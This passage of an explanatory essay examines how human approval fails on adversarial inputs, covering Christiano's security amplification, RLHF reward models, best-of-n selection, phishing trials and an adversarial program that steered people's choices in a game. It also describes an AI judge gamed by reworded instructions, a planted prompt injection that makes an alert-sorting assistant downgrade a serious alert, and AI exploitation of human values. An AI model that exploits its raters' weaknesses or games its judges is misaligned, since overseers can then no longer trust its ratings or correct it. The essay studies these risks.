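# Inputs that make human judgement fail: trickery, threats, interface faults and strange stimuli in human approval

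## The claim that every form of human judgement fails on some inputs

Many decisions depend on a person's judgement. A bank official confirms a transfer before the money leaves, and contractors for an AI company mark which of two chatbot answers is better. These people make mistakes when they are tired or the question is hard, but also because of what they have in front of them, such as a forged invoice, a threat, a confusing screen or a picture that the eye misreads. AI safety researchers have a particular reason to worry about this second kind of mistake. They want to use human approval to steer AI systems, and a strong search for approval may find the inputs on which approval is least reliable.

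In an essay of 26 October 2016, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), wrote that any particular implementation of human judgement will behave "surprisingly badly" on many inputs. His examples included trickery, threats, bugs in the user interface and "snow-crash-style weirdness". He drew an analogy with computer security, where complicated systems typically turn out to have many vulnerabilities, meaning properties that make them fail on some inputs an attacker can supply. He expected both human judgement and machines to have such vulnerabilities.

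This is an observation, and Christiano offered no proof and no count. It is also narrower than it may sound. For each way of obtaining a judgement there are inputs that break it, which leaves open whether any single input breaks them all. Nor did he think people easy to exploit. The same essay treats humans as a relatively secure starting point, because other humans cannot reliably exploit them. (Telephone fraud is some reason to doubt even that.)

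The claim was pressing because Christiano wanted to base AI systems on human judgement. In December 2014 he had proposed systems that estimate how highly a human overseer would rate each action after long thought, then take the action with the highest expected rating. By 2016 he had in mind a cycle in which developers train a system on a person's judgement, combine many copies of it into a system that judges more carefully, train a new system on the result, and repeat. A system that learns to imitate a person, or to win that person's approval, fails on the same inputs as the person, so each round would also have to make those inputs harder to find. Christiano called this task security amplification. If it worked, people could let modest, trustworthy systems score the results of enormous searches, where inherited flaws would otherwise do the most damage.

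### What an implementation of human judgement includes

The phrase "implementation of human judgement" covers the person or group who decides, as well as the screen, the time limit, the incentives and the procedure through which the decision reaches whoever acts on it.

An early experiment shows how much the procedure can matter. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on the preferences of contractors. The contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of video clips. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. They could prefer either clip, call them equal or declare them impossible to compare, which excluded the pair from the data. If the same contractor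 had ten minutes and a second camera angle, some of her answers would presumably change. Her values and eyesight would be the same, but she would be judging through a different implementation, with different weak points.

Another reason to count the interface as part of the judgement is that the recorded answer is what trains the robot or moves the money. If the approver (the person whose yes, no or rating decides what happens) thinks "no" but the system records "yes", every later step proceeds on "yes".

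A bad input is one on which an implementation gives an answer that the same people would reject on full, free and informed reflection. All four of Christiano's kinds occur in ordinary life. A man buys a used car with 60,000 kilometres on the dial, which the seller has wound back from 160,000. The buyer reasons soundly from a false fact, as people who are tricked usually do. A driving examiner passes a dangerous driver because he has mentioned where her children go to school. She knows he drives badly, but she gives in to the threat. Travellers at an airport rate the toilets by pressing a green or a red button, and the red one has stopped working. The record is useless, even though the travellers' judgements may all be right. A homeowner refuses to pay for tiling because the rows look crooked, when a spirit level would show that they are straight. Offset rows of black and white tiles produce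 this illusion in nearly everyone, including people who know about it.

The tiles are a mild case of what Christiano meant when he alluded to *Snow Crash*, Neal Stephenson's 1992 science fiction novel. In the novel, a hacker looks at an image that resembles television static, and it damages his brain because years of work with binary code have left him able to take in the pattern without meaning to. The image acts directly on his perception, below the level of reasoning, rather than by persuading or frightening him. Even if no real image could do this, people did not design their own perceptual systems, do not fully understand them, and may respond to some stimuli in ways unrelated to what the stimuli mean.

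The definition depends on there being a fact about what people would say on reflection. There may be no such fact on matters of taste, or on questions where reflection itself changes people's values. Christiano called "behaves badly" a slippery notion and settled for something like failing to do even roughly what people want. That standard is precise enough for the examples of the used car and the broken button.

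### Training on approval

The best-known method of training AI systems on human approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. Next they collect people's preferences between outputs and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an output. Finally they adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its outputs high scores. Developers use a reward model because people are slow to rate outputs. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, and the reward model rated the rest. Lambert calls the reward signal in RLHF "at best a proxy objective". RLHF became famous with ChatGPT and is now one stage of a longer process, which also includes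 training on tasks whose answers a program can check.

A reward model can fail by accurately predicting a rating that the human should not have given, or by predicting a rating that no human would give. Christiano's claim concerns the first kind of failure, where the mistake is the human's and even a perfect reward model would reproduce it. He acknowledged that the learning process adds its own vulnerabilities, but set them aside as a separate problem.

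### Random error, systematic error and adversarial input

Human raters are inconsistent. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the comparison. Half of those random answers are right by chance, so the rater is wrong about 5% of the time on an easy pair. The majority vote of three such independent raters is wrong less than 1% of the time, so developers can reduce this kind of random error by paying for more raters.

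Suppose a two-second clip shows a simulated robot doing a beautiful backflip, but the robot lands on its head just after the clip ends. All three raters would approve, and so would three hundred. This is a systematic error, meaning that people repeat it on the same input, so asking more people only makes the wrong answer look better supported. The assumption that 10% of answers are random does not account for this kind of error.

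An adversarial input is a bad input found or built by a search for bad inputs. The term describes how the input reached the approver and doesn't imply malice. If the misleading backflip turns up once among thousands of clips and nobody acts on it, it is an ordinary bad input. If a training process then keeps producing similar backflips because the first one scored well, the later clips are adversarial inputs, even though everyone involved wanted the robot to land on its feet.

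### Why a search for approval finds bad inputs

The simplest search of this kind goes by the name of best-of-n sampling. A model produces n candidate outputs, the approver or a reward model scores each one, and the system keeps the highest. Suppose that a share e of all candidates fools the approver into giving a top score. A single candidate is harmless in this respect with probability 1 − e, and n independent candidates are all harmless with probability (1 − e)^n. The chance that the pool contains at least one fooling output is therefore 1 − (1 − e)^n. For an approver who is fooled by only one output in 10,000, it grows like this:

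| Number of candidates (n) | Chance that at least one fools the approver |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 1% |
| 1,000 | about 10% |
| 10,000 | about 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% |

The approver is equally good in every row, and only the number of candidates searched changes. Training her better helps less than one might hope. If she wrongly approves only one output in a million, the chance that at least one candidate fools her reaches 63% at a million candidates instead of 10,000. No person will read a million candidates, but a reward model can score them, and if it has learned her mistakes, it will give the fooling output the same top mark she would.

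Selecting the highest-rated output also makes random error a problem. If a thousand outputs each receive one rating, the winner probably ranks first partly because its rating was too high by chance. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) makes the same point about AI evaluators, for which a larger pool of candidates makes it more likely that one has a large error in its favour, whether from noise or from bias. An easy remedy for noise is to rate the winner again, which will tend to reveal the error, but a new rating will repeat a systematic error.

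### Whether the fooling output wins

The formula gives the chance that the pool contains a fooling output. That output does harm only if it is chosen, and the argument relies heavily on the assumption, which does not always hold, that fooling outputs outrank honest ones.

If an approver can only accept or reject, an honest output that passes ties with a fooling one, and the system has no basis for choosing between them. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) analyses a yes/no scorer like this and finds that generating more candidates makes up for wrong rejections. It does not make up for wrong acceptances, because the share of accepted outputs that are wrong does not depend on n. That share is e/(e + h), where e is, as before, the share of all outputs that fool the approver and h is the share that deserve to pass and do. If half of all outputs are good and one in 10,000 fools the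 approver, the system selects a fooling output about once in 5,000 times. If the task is so hard that only one output in 10,000 is good, and the same share fools the approver, it selects a fooling output half the time.

With a yes/no approver, the danger comes more from hard tasks than from large n itself, but in practice the two go together because people search longest on tasks where good outputs are rare. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured a similar effect in mathematics, with an automatic verifier as the approver. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before the verifier accepted a solution, and human experts then rechecked a sample of the accepted solutions. In that sample, 28% of the solutions that took two attempts were wrong, compared with 35% of those that took three or four and 49% of those that took five to eight. When two language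 models did the recheck instead, they marked only 24.4% and 12.6% of the solutions in the five-to-eight group as wrong. Training on the results of the longer search did not help. A small Llama model trained on the best of 16 candidates averaged 20.7 on five sets of mathematics problems, against 21.7 for the same model trained on the best of two, although the longer search had supplied three times as many training examples. The one-point drop is small, and the verifier's error rates are no guide to a human's, but the expression e/(e + h) applies to both.

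With graded scores, the size of the search matters again, and a larger search can either help or hurt. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If both groups' scores follow bell curves and correct answers score higher on average, searching improves the result when n, the number of answers sampled, is small, because the averages decide the contest. When n is large, only the highest scores in each group matter, so the group with the wider spread wins. Accuracy therefore rises and then falls towards zero if wrong answers have the wider spread, but more searching keeps helping if correct answers do.

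The estimated turning point is n* = exp(d² / 2s²), where d is how far the correct answers' average score exceeds the wrong answers', and s is how much larger the standard deviation of the wrong answers' scores is. With d = 2 and s = 0.5, the wrong answers catch up at roughly 3,000 candidates. Halving s to 0.25 raises the estimate to nearly 80 trillion, so in practice they never catch up. A small difference in how erratically the approver scores wrong answers thus determines whether the problem arises. Yano and colleagues report that experiments with synthetic data and with real reward models' scores agree with the theory.

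Whether a misleading answer can win more approval than any honest one surely depends on the task. There is some reason to expect that it can on difficult questions. An honest answer has to fit the facts, and sometimes has to admit that nobody knows, which limits how impressive it can be. An answer that only needs to win approval has no such limit. On easy questions, many honest answers already earn full marks, so misleading ones have no advantage and the argument that approval favours them is much weaker.

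### No attacker is needed

A judge's errors can be exploited without anyone intending it, though some later cases do involve bad intent. A process that keeps whatever scores well will keep an output that fools the judge for the same reason that it keeps a good one. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, observes that the optimiser need not represent the evaluator's defect to exploit it, and that this can happen whether developers retrain a model, select among its outputs or revise its standing instructions. One of his examples comes from a production system in which an AI judge graded the reasons that another model gave for its decisions. An automatic revision of that model's instructions raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new instructions had the model use the vocabulary the judge favoured, but the model's precision at finding actual defects did not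 change.

The example also shows where the table above understates the risk. The formula treats e as fixed and assumes that every candidate is drawn afresh from the same source. That describes best-of-n fairly well, because best-of-n can only find a fooling output the model could already produce, and it needs enough draws to hit one. Retraining or new instructions change the source. Once the trick has succeeded, the next batch contains more of it, and a flaw that began in one in 10,000 outputs may turn up in most of them.

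### Prevalence and attack difficulty

Christiano preferred to measure an approver's security by how hard it is to find a bad input. He also considered prevalence, the share of inputs from some stated distribution that are bad. He argued that if finding a bad input is exponentially hard, nobody will run into one in practice, even though such inputs exist.

Testers can hardly detect bad inputs when their prevalence is low. If one input in 10,000 is bad, a test on 1,000 random inputs will include no bad ones nine times in ten. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that tests of language models typically use hundreds to thousands of queries while deployed models handle billions a day, so failures too rare to appear in testing still happen in use. A more serious problem would remain even if testers could measure prevalence exactly, because prevalence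 describes how often failures occur when inputs arrive at random, and attackers and optimisers do not choose inputs at random.

A bicycle lock with four wheels of ten digits opens at one setting in 10,000, so a thief who tries them in turn needs about 5,000 attempts on average. If the lock is badly made and each wheel clicks faintly at its right digit, he needs at most 40, even though still only one setting in 10,000 opens it. A fifth wheel would make his task ten times as long on the good lock but add at most ten attempts on the bad one.

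An approver's ratings can guide a search toward misleading answers. If the approver scores a slightly misleading answer slightly higher, and a more misleading one higher still, the search can follow the rising scores to an answer that random sampling would never have produced. This is why Christiano wanted each round of security amplification to multiply the difficulty of an attack. If each round added only a fixed amount of work, the difficulty would grow only in proportion to the number of rounds.

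Attack difficulty is harder to define than prevalence. Christiano conceded that it is not a single number. It depends on what the searcher knows about the approver, how many attempts go unnoticed, and whether each failed attempt returns a score or only a refusal. An official who is very hard for a stranger to deceive in one telephone call may be fairly easy to deceive for someone who has watched her work for a month.

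## How far human judgement resembles a vulnerable computer system

Christiano's expectation about people came from experience with software, where engineers keep finding security flaws in programs they had thought sound. For example, a library's program might look up borrowers with a command like *find the borrower whose surname is '...'*, pasting whatever the librarian types between the quotation marks and sending the whole line to the database. This works for Smith and Jones. But if the librarian types O'Brien, the database reads the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark, takes O as the surname, and treats *Brien* as the next part of the command. This produces only an error message, but someone who chose the text after the apostrophe carefully could make the database carry out a command of their own, because the program doesn't separate names from instructions.

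Nobody in this story was unusually careless. The form accepts any text and the database runs any well-formed command, as their makers intended, and the flaw appears only when the two work together. The programmer assumed that surnames contain no quotation marks, probably without noticing the assumption, and tested the program on ordinary names. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, finds that attackers exploit weaknesses like these, where defenders failed to anticipate some behaviour or no one wrote down an assumption. He adds that defenders are uncertain about the whole system, while an attacker needs only one way in.

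Programmers have known for decades how to avoid this mistake, by sending the name and the command separately, but they still make it. MITRE (2025), which maintains the standard list of software weaknesses, counted almost 1,000 more cases of the library's flaw than a year earlier, and over 3,000 more cases of a related flaw in which a web page runs a visitor's text as code.

A tester could perhaps try every surname in the country, but not every possible written message. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000^1000 = 10^4000 different 1,000-word messages, while the observable universe holds about 10^80 atoms. Nearly all of these messages are gibberish, so suppose that only 10^1000 make sense. If one sensible message in 10^100 would mislead a given approver, there are 10^900 misleading messages, but a tester drawing at random would almost certainly never find one.

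A large number of possible inputs doesn't prove that any of them are bad. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has over 10^38 possible inputs and can be right on all of them. Addition follows a short rule, and an engineer can prove that the program obeys it. No one has a rule like that for human judgement, so testers have to rely on samples.

### Whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the main public catalogue of software flaws, held 321 records in 1999 and over 240,000 by October 2024, according to MITRE's *CVE Program Celebrates 25 Years of Impact in Cybersecurity* (2024). The Stack, a technology news site, reports 48,185 for 2025 alone. The monthly counts in *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset from the research institute Epoch AI, add up to about 88,800 for January to October 2026, compared with about 39,400 for the same months of 2025.

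A CVE record does not always correspond to a distinct vulnerability. Jericho (2026), in *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean*, points to duplicates that even experienced analysts miss, and to records of bugs that make a program unstable without letting anyone attack it. Reporting habits also affect the number of records. When the Linux project began issuing its own CVE numbers in February 2024, it assigned them to thousands of bug fixes. The catalogue can only list what people have found, so it doesn't show how much is left, which a defender would most like to know.

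The security writer Bruce Schneier asked whether software vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Each repair noticeably reduces attackers' options if vulnerabilities are sparse, but changes almost nothing if they are dense, because there is always another to find. Schneier called them plentiful, though unevenly spread. Dan Geer, another security veteran, thought them "scarce enough" that a single buyer could corner the world market. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023), which quotes both men, argues from the theory of computation that any modern software in use always has more. Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) takes a middle position, arguing that enough work can make a much-studied program such as the Chrome browser fairly free of vulnerabilities, but that the world writes new code faster than anyone can study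 it.

In 2017 researchers at the research institute RAND obtained a private collection of zero-day exploits, which are tools for attacking flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. They wanted to know how often somebody else independently found and disclosed the same flaw (Ablon, 2017, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*). CyberScoop reports that this happened with 0.87% of the flaws within 90 days, 5.7% within a year, and only 40% over 14 years, the longest period in the data. The average flaw lasted 6.9 years.

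A low rate of rediscovery suggests a large supply of flaws. Suppose two people search the same program separately and each finds 100 flaws. If 50 are the same, the program probably has about 200 (100 × 100 / 50). If only six are the same, the estimate rises to nearly 1,700. This assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, that both people look in the same places and that both report what they find. The RAND data meet none of these conditions well. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the collection was small and perhaps unusual, and that it shows how often flaws became public, which is not quite what critics of secret stockpiles worry about. As a counterexample to low rediscovery, two teams found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, which Schneier called an odd coincidence.

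Searches with AI have since tested whether long study rids a program of bugs. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find vulnerabilities on its own, and gave trusted partners access so that they could fix their software. By 22 May Anthropic claimed that people had used the model to identify more than 10,000 bugs of high or critical severity, not all of them yet public. This is a company's claim about its own product, but public disclosures also rose. A dashboard run by Dror Poleg counts high-severity disclosures from twenty major suppliers, including Apple, Google, Linux and OpenSSL, whose products experts have examined for years. It shows 2,363 in July 2026, up from 433 a year earlier.

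Some of the rise comes from increased reporting. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) found that records up to the end of April were running 46% above forecast, and attributed nearly all of the excess to two organisations that had greatly increased their reporting. That explains the spring better than the autumn. Epoch AI's monthly total rose from 5,650 in April to 17,004 in October, and November had kept up October's daily pace as of the 21st. If careful human review had left few flaws in the major programs, one might expect a better searcher to exhaust them and the count to fall. It had not fallen by then, which favours Schneier's side of the argument, although flaws in newly written code also add to the count.

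### People and programs as targets

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes degrees of access to a target that also apply to human judgement. With black-box access, an attacker knows only roughly how the target judges. With grey-box access he can also ask it questions and see the answers, and with white-box access he has the complete code. Attackers can often look inside a program, but they never get more than grey-box access to a human approver, because no one can inspect her brain to find the step at which a forged invoice starts to look genuine.

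An attacker also can't copy a human approver. He can install a program at home, send it a million inputs overnight and fail in private as often as he likes, but the approver answers slowly and may tell someone about a strange request. She also changes from one request to the next, and not always for the better, since people who face a long run of approvals tend to start approving them with little scrutiny. The attacker can practise on people who resemble her, or on a surrogate model (a program that predicts human responses), but he can't be sure that what works on them will work on her.

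These protections hold only while the person does the judging herself. A reward model trained on her judgements responds in a fraction of a second, its developers can copy it freely, and anyone who holds its weights (the numbers that determine what it does) has white-box access. An attack that would have taken months of studying her may therefore take an afternoon on the reward model. Because a good reward model reproduces her systematic errors, the same attack may still work on her.

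People also notice when something looks wrong. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, imagine an AI assistant that sorts security alerts. An attacker plants an instruction in a document the assistant later retrieves, and the assistant obeys it and downgrades a serious alert. As with Mrs O'Brien's apostrophe, the system treats data as an instruction. A human analyst who found a line in a document telling her to ignore an alert would probably look at that alert harder. Dykstra adds that people say when they don't know and refer the question to someone more senior, while current AI systems write in nearly the same fluent tone whether or not they have good grounds. But people become suspicious when something looks odd, so suspicion gives little protection against a forgery that looks normal.

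Colleagues can notice what the approver misses. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months while the company sent them simulated phishing emails, which imitate a trusted sender to make the reader click a link or give up a password. Employees' reports revealed new campaigns quickly, and people kept reporting throughout the study. This works because many people receive similar messages and any one of them can raise the alarm, so it doesn't help a contractor who rates chatbot answers alone.

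### Repairing people: a trial of phishing training

When engineers find a flaw in a program, they send a patch to every copy, because every copy has the flaw. Geer called the Heartbleed flaw a "common mode failure", one fault that brings down many systems at once. *Dan Geer on Heartbleed and Software Monocultures* (Schneier, 2014) quotes an essay in which Geer argued that people must be able to upgrade the software they rely on after it is in use, "because errors are statistical while exploitation is not".

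Training is the closest human equivalent to a software patch, and one large experiment measured its effect. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing at UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre, between January and October 2023. The hospital randomly assigned 19,789 active full-time employees to five groups of roughly 3,950. Clicking the link in an email counted as a failure. People in the control group who clicked saw an ordinary "page not found" error. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw either general advice or advice about the email that had fooled them, presented as either a page to read or an exercise with questions. Each group was subdivided so that people received the emails in different orders.

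Across the ten emails, the trained groups' average failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's rate of about 14%, so training prevented roughly one failure in eight. The difference is statistically significant and probably real, but an attacker gains far more by writing a better email than the hospital gains by training its staff. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy.

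Part of the explanation is that few people absorbed the training. A typical email fooled about 10% of its recipients, so about 90% saw no training that month. Of those who did, more than half left the page within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter formally completed the material. People who completed the interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later email, although they may have been more careful to begin with. The trial therefore shows the effect of training as hospitals and companies now deliver it, and good training that people finished might do better.

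Earlier results are mixed. Lain and colleagues found that training of this kind could make employees more susceptible, and *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) observed that it can leave them overconfident. In a smaller trial that Ho and colleagues describe, trained employees improved slightly, but no more than colleagues who had received only an email warning of the consequences of failing again. If that result holds, the benefit comes from a reminder to be careful. People need such reminders often because their memory of the last attack fades, whereas a program keeps a patch until someone removes it. Consistent with this, scores on security quizzes fell back to their old level four or five months after a lesson in some studies, and after one month in another. At the hospital, employees who had just finished their compulsory annual course clicked about as often as those who were overdue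 for it.

The trial gives a rough idea of how well an attack transfers from one person to another. Even the vacation email failed on more than two thirds of its recipients, whereas a working attack on a program generally works on every unpatched copy. The failure rate is a serious obstacle for someone who has to fool one particular approver, but much less of one for a thief who needs any employee's password, because even the less effective Outlook email caught nearly one recipient in fifty.

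Repeated attempts eventually fooled most of the staff. In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, and by the eighth 56% had clicked at least once. This is close to what the formula for best-of-n sampling, 1 − (1 − e)^n, predicts, where e is the failure rate per email and n is the number of emails. The average failure rate was about 13% and each employee received seven or eight emails, which would give about 64% if every email were an independent draw. The actual figure is a little lower, as one would expect if some people are warier than others. Most employees who resisted an email had no lasting immunity, and Ho and colleagues likewise found that avoiding one email did little to predict whether someone would avoid the next.

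UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the researchers recommended organisations focus on two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, and on password managers that work only on the correct website. In Christiano's terms, these measures repair the implementation of human judgement rather than the human, because they leave employees as easy to fool as before but change what happens after they are fooled.

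### From approval to human values

The bad inputs described so far lead people to approve things they should reject. In late 2018, the computer scientist Wei Dai extended the worry to what people value. Machine learning systems go wrong on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool them, and on situations unlike those in their training data. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different. People formed their values in a narrow range of circumstances and may give close to random answers outside it.

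An AI system could expose this weakness without any ill will. It might give people power faster than their moral thinking can adapt, or invent pleasures as hard to resist as the worst video game addictions. It might sincerely try to work out what someone wants most, and in doing so search for whatever that person's values respond to most strongly, which could be an adversarial example. Dai also considered deliberate attacks, and thought the attacker would have the easier task because he can check whether his target has accepted the new belief and adjust his approach if not. The defender has to tell manipulation from useful information without a good test for doing so.

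This claim is more troubling than Christiano's because the test for a bad input is what people would say on reflection, and that test works only if reflection can be trusted. If an argument can corrupt the reflection, the person will endorse the result afterwards. One reader objected that a value system can hardly be wrong about itself, since it is the only standard there is. Dai replied that he didn't know how to formalise the idea, but that it seemed wrong to treat a person's near-random reactions to very strange situations as her real values and then maximise them.

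The analogy also changed Dai's view of people. He had thought of them as having something like software bugs, which cause trouble in rare cases. He came to think that people may behave sensibly only in a small region of possible inputs, with bad behaviour all around it. This puts him on the dense side of the dispute over whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Christiano agreed that people behave badly on some inputs and that deliberating well is hard, but he thought the available solutions differed from those in machine learning, and he gave the problem less priority than Dai did.

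Dai had listed moral and philosophical reflection among people's built-in safety mechanisms. A commenter, cousin_it, disagreed, arguing that reflection is the dangerous part because it can lead anywhere, and that instinct keeps it in check. If someone's theory of society implies that a whole class of people must die to bring about a golden age, a gut feeling that killing them is wrong may be all that stops him.

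Dai answered with the case of a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem to be sentient. The owner must decide whether she may switch it off. She must also decide whether saving the game first makes this more acceptable, even if she never means to resume it, and whether it matters that an identical copy is running elsewhere. Refusing to switch anything off is not a safe default either, since it could use up resources that would do more good elsewhere. Few people have instincts about such questions, and even fewer would trust those instincts.

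Dai later partly accepted the objection, and suggested that instinct and explicit reasoning act as safety checks for each other. When they disagree, people feel confused and slow down. This seems right, and the library program has no such defence. It fails when both are wrong in the same direction, as in motivated reasoning, or when confidence in one overrides the other. Dai thought the arrangement might often be good enough against other human beings, though he counted cults and Nazism among its failures, and he doubted that it would hold against a much stronger search. Another researcher in the discussion was more hopeful, because people have used explicit reasoning to cope with environments very unlike the one in which humans evolved, while image classifiers can fail on pictures almost identical to those they trained on. But the researcher also noted that the same adversarial example tends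 to work on several differently built neural networks, so a second judge of a similar kind adds little safety.

### Whether AI control needs security at all

If human judgement has so many weak points, a designer may prefer a system whose safety doesn't depend on removing them. Dai raised this with Christiano in 2016, shortly before the essay on security amplification. Christiano had suggested that AI control and computer security involve basically the same problems. Dai agreed that a security mindset is useful, but hoped that AI systems wouldn't have to withstand adversarial inputs.

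Christiano replied that it depends on the adversary. He would be content with a system that could withstand any attacker no smarter than the best AI that could be built with the available computing power. He thought ordinary vulnerabilities are so bad because an attacker can exploit them without being much smarter than the defender.

Dai didn't see how a more modest adversary made the task easier. He knew of two ways to secure a system. One is to prove that it is secure, but that would require a formal definition of "no smarter than the best AI", which nobody has. The other is to find the flaws before the attacker does, which fails if the attacker is even slightly smarter. Christiano thought the only viable option was to train the system against a team of dedicated attackers. Dai replied that such a team can find only some kinds of flaw, and that it relies on a human judge to say which results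 count as disasters, some of which the judge won't recognise. Christiano said he had nothing close to a solution, and put his hope in an idea that became security amplification.

The bug reports of 2026 give some support to Dai's point about finding flaws first. If Anthropic's figures are roughly right, a model that was better at searching than human defenders found thousands of serious flaws they had missed. The reports also illustrate Christiano's condition, since Anthropic gave defenders the model before announcing it. No one can patch an approver's mind in the same way, so early warning would help her less.

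One response to these vulnerabilities is to build AI systems that have no reason to look for bad inputs. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* compares alignment proposals by whether the main system could exploit the systems that judge it and whether it would gain by doing so. It rates the risk as high for RLHF, where the main system gains by fooling the reward model, and as low to medium for systems that only imitate human behaviour. Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, similarly distinguishes an AI that aims at whatever people would rate highly from an AI that has human values itself. Only the first has a motive to find the inputs that most inflate people's ratings. However, his distinction concerns what a finished system is trying to do, not how it is trained. If developers train it by rewarding whatever people approve of, the training process will still favour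 behaviour that wins approval, even if the finished system wouldn't seek it.

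## A trained program that steered people's choices

An attacker who can't practise on a human approver may practise on a model of human responses instead. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) tested whether weaknesses found using such a model also exist in people.

The researchers first fitted a small recurrent neural network to records of people playing a simple game under ordinary conditions. A recurrent network keeps a running summary of what has happened so far and updates it after every turn. This one took in each choice and its result, and gave probabilities for the player's next choice. The researchers adjusted it until it gave high probabilities to the choices people had made.

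They then froze this surrogate and trained a second program, the adversary, against it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. The adversary controlled part of the game, such as when a player would win, and its score rose whenever the surrogate did what the researchers wanted. Training maximised the total score over a whole game, so the adversary could give up points early to gain more later. For the first game, the researchers trained adversaries with 18 combinations of settings, each for up to 900,000 steps, and kept the best. This much training would have been impractical with live players.

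Finally, new people played against the finished adversary. In most games, the surrogate tracked each person's choices and passed a running summary to the adversary, which set up the next turn. The surrogate had been trained only on data from people who had not faced an adversary, so the method relied on people's ordinary behaviour predicting their behaviour under attack.

### Two squares with the same number of rewards

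Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, had designed the first game for a competition among researchers. A player sees two squares and picks one, 100 times. A smiley face means she has won a cent, and a sad face means she has won nothing. Before each pick, the program decides whether the left square, the right square, both or neither would pay. Each square must carry exactly 25 rewards over the session. The player never sees what the other square would have paid.

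Dezfouli and colleagues fitted their surrogate to data from 484 players and trained the adversary to steer players towards one square, the target. They then tested it on 157 new people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. These people chose the target 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% for an even split.

The adversary did this through timing. A reward counts towards the 25 whether or not the player collects it, so the adversary tended to put the target's rewards on turns when the player was likely to pick the target, and the other square's rewards on turns when she was unlikely to pick that square. Suppose a player picks the target 70 times in 100. If the other square's rewards fall on turns when she has a 10% chance of picking it, she collects about 2.5 of them. If the target's rewards fall on turns when she has an 80% chance of picking it, she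 collects about 20. She has then been rewarded on 20 of her 70 target picks, or 29%, and on 2.5 of her 30 picks of the other square, or 8%. She sensibly keeps picking the target, which makes it even easier for the adversary to place the other square's remaining rewards on turns when she won't collect them.

In simulated games, the adversary did this by adjusting the rewards turn by turn. It might begin with a run of rewards on the target. Once the player had settled there, it used up the other square's rewards on turns when the player chose the target and so didn't see them. It also rewarded the target less often, saving some rewards for later. If the player switched squares, it briefly rewarded the target more often to bring them back. Some simulated players tended to try the other square once, win nothing and return to the target on the next turn. The adversary placed the other square's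 reward on that next turn, so these players missed it.

Every smiley and sad face was accurate, so someone checking each message on the player's screen would have found nothing false. She went wrong by treating what she had seen as a fair sample of what the squares offered, which is reasonable when nobody is choosing the sample. Showing her what the other square would have paid would presumably have defeated the method, since the adversary could no longer hide anything.

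It is less clear that the players chose badly. Both squares carried the same rewards, so preferring one was not in itself a mistake. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the winning entry in Dan and Loewenstein's competition, which gives the best evidence of how much players lose through such a bias. The 262 people who faced it won about 25 rewards each, as many as they would have earned by picking at random. Those who divided their picks fairly evenly won 28 on average, against 24.6 for the rest, partly because the program often had to release many of the rewards on the square it steered people away from near the end, when only people still trying both squares found them. A player who saw the full schedule afterwards would probably wish she had switched, but she would have lost only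 three or four cents.

The winning entry also shows that a rule written by hand, without fitting a model to anyone, can produce this bias. The rule rewarded every second pick of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, and broke off the pattern whenever the player chose the other square. Players chose the target 69.8% of the time, the best result in a competition that tested 3,521 people and almost the same as the trained adversary's 70% in its separate experiment. The team recalls in *Behind RaCaS* that the idea came from colleagues who tried early versions and kept saying they had worked out the logic. Even the team's best fixed schedule, which ignored what the player did, reached about 64%. Two researchers with a good hunch about people could therefore do roughly as well as the surrogate method. The surrogate method's advantage is that it needs only records of people playing, not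 a hunch, so its developers could apply it to quite different games.

### Rare signals and repaid trust

In the second game, each player watched 350 shapes appear one after another. The player had to press the space bar for the common shape, which made up 90% of them, and not press it for the rare one. The adversary could change the order of the shapes but not the number of rare ones, and it received no information about how the individual player was doing.

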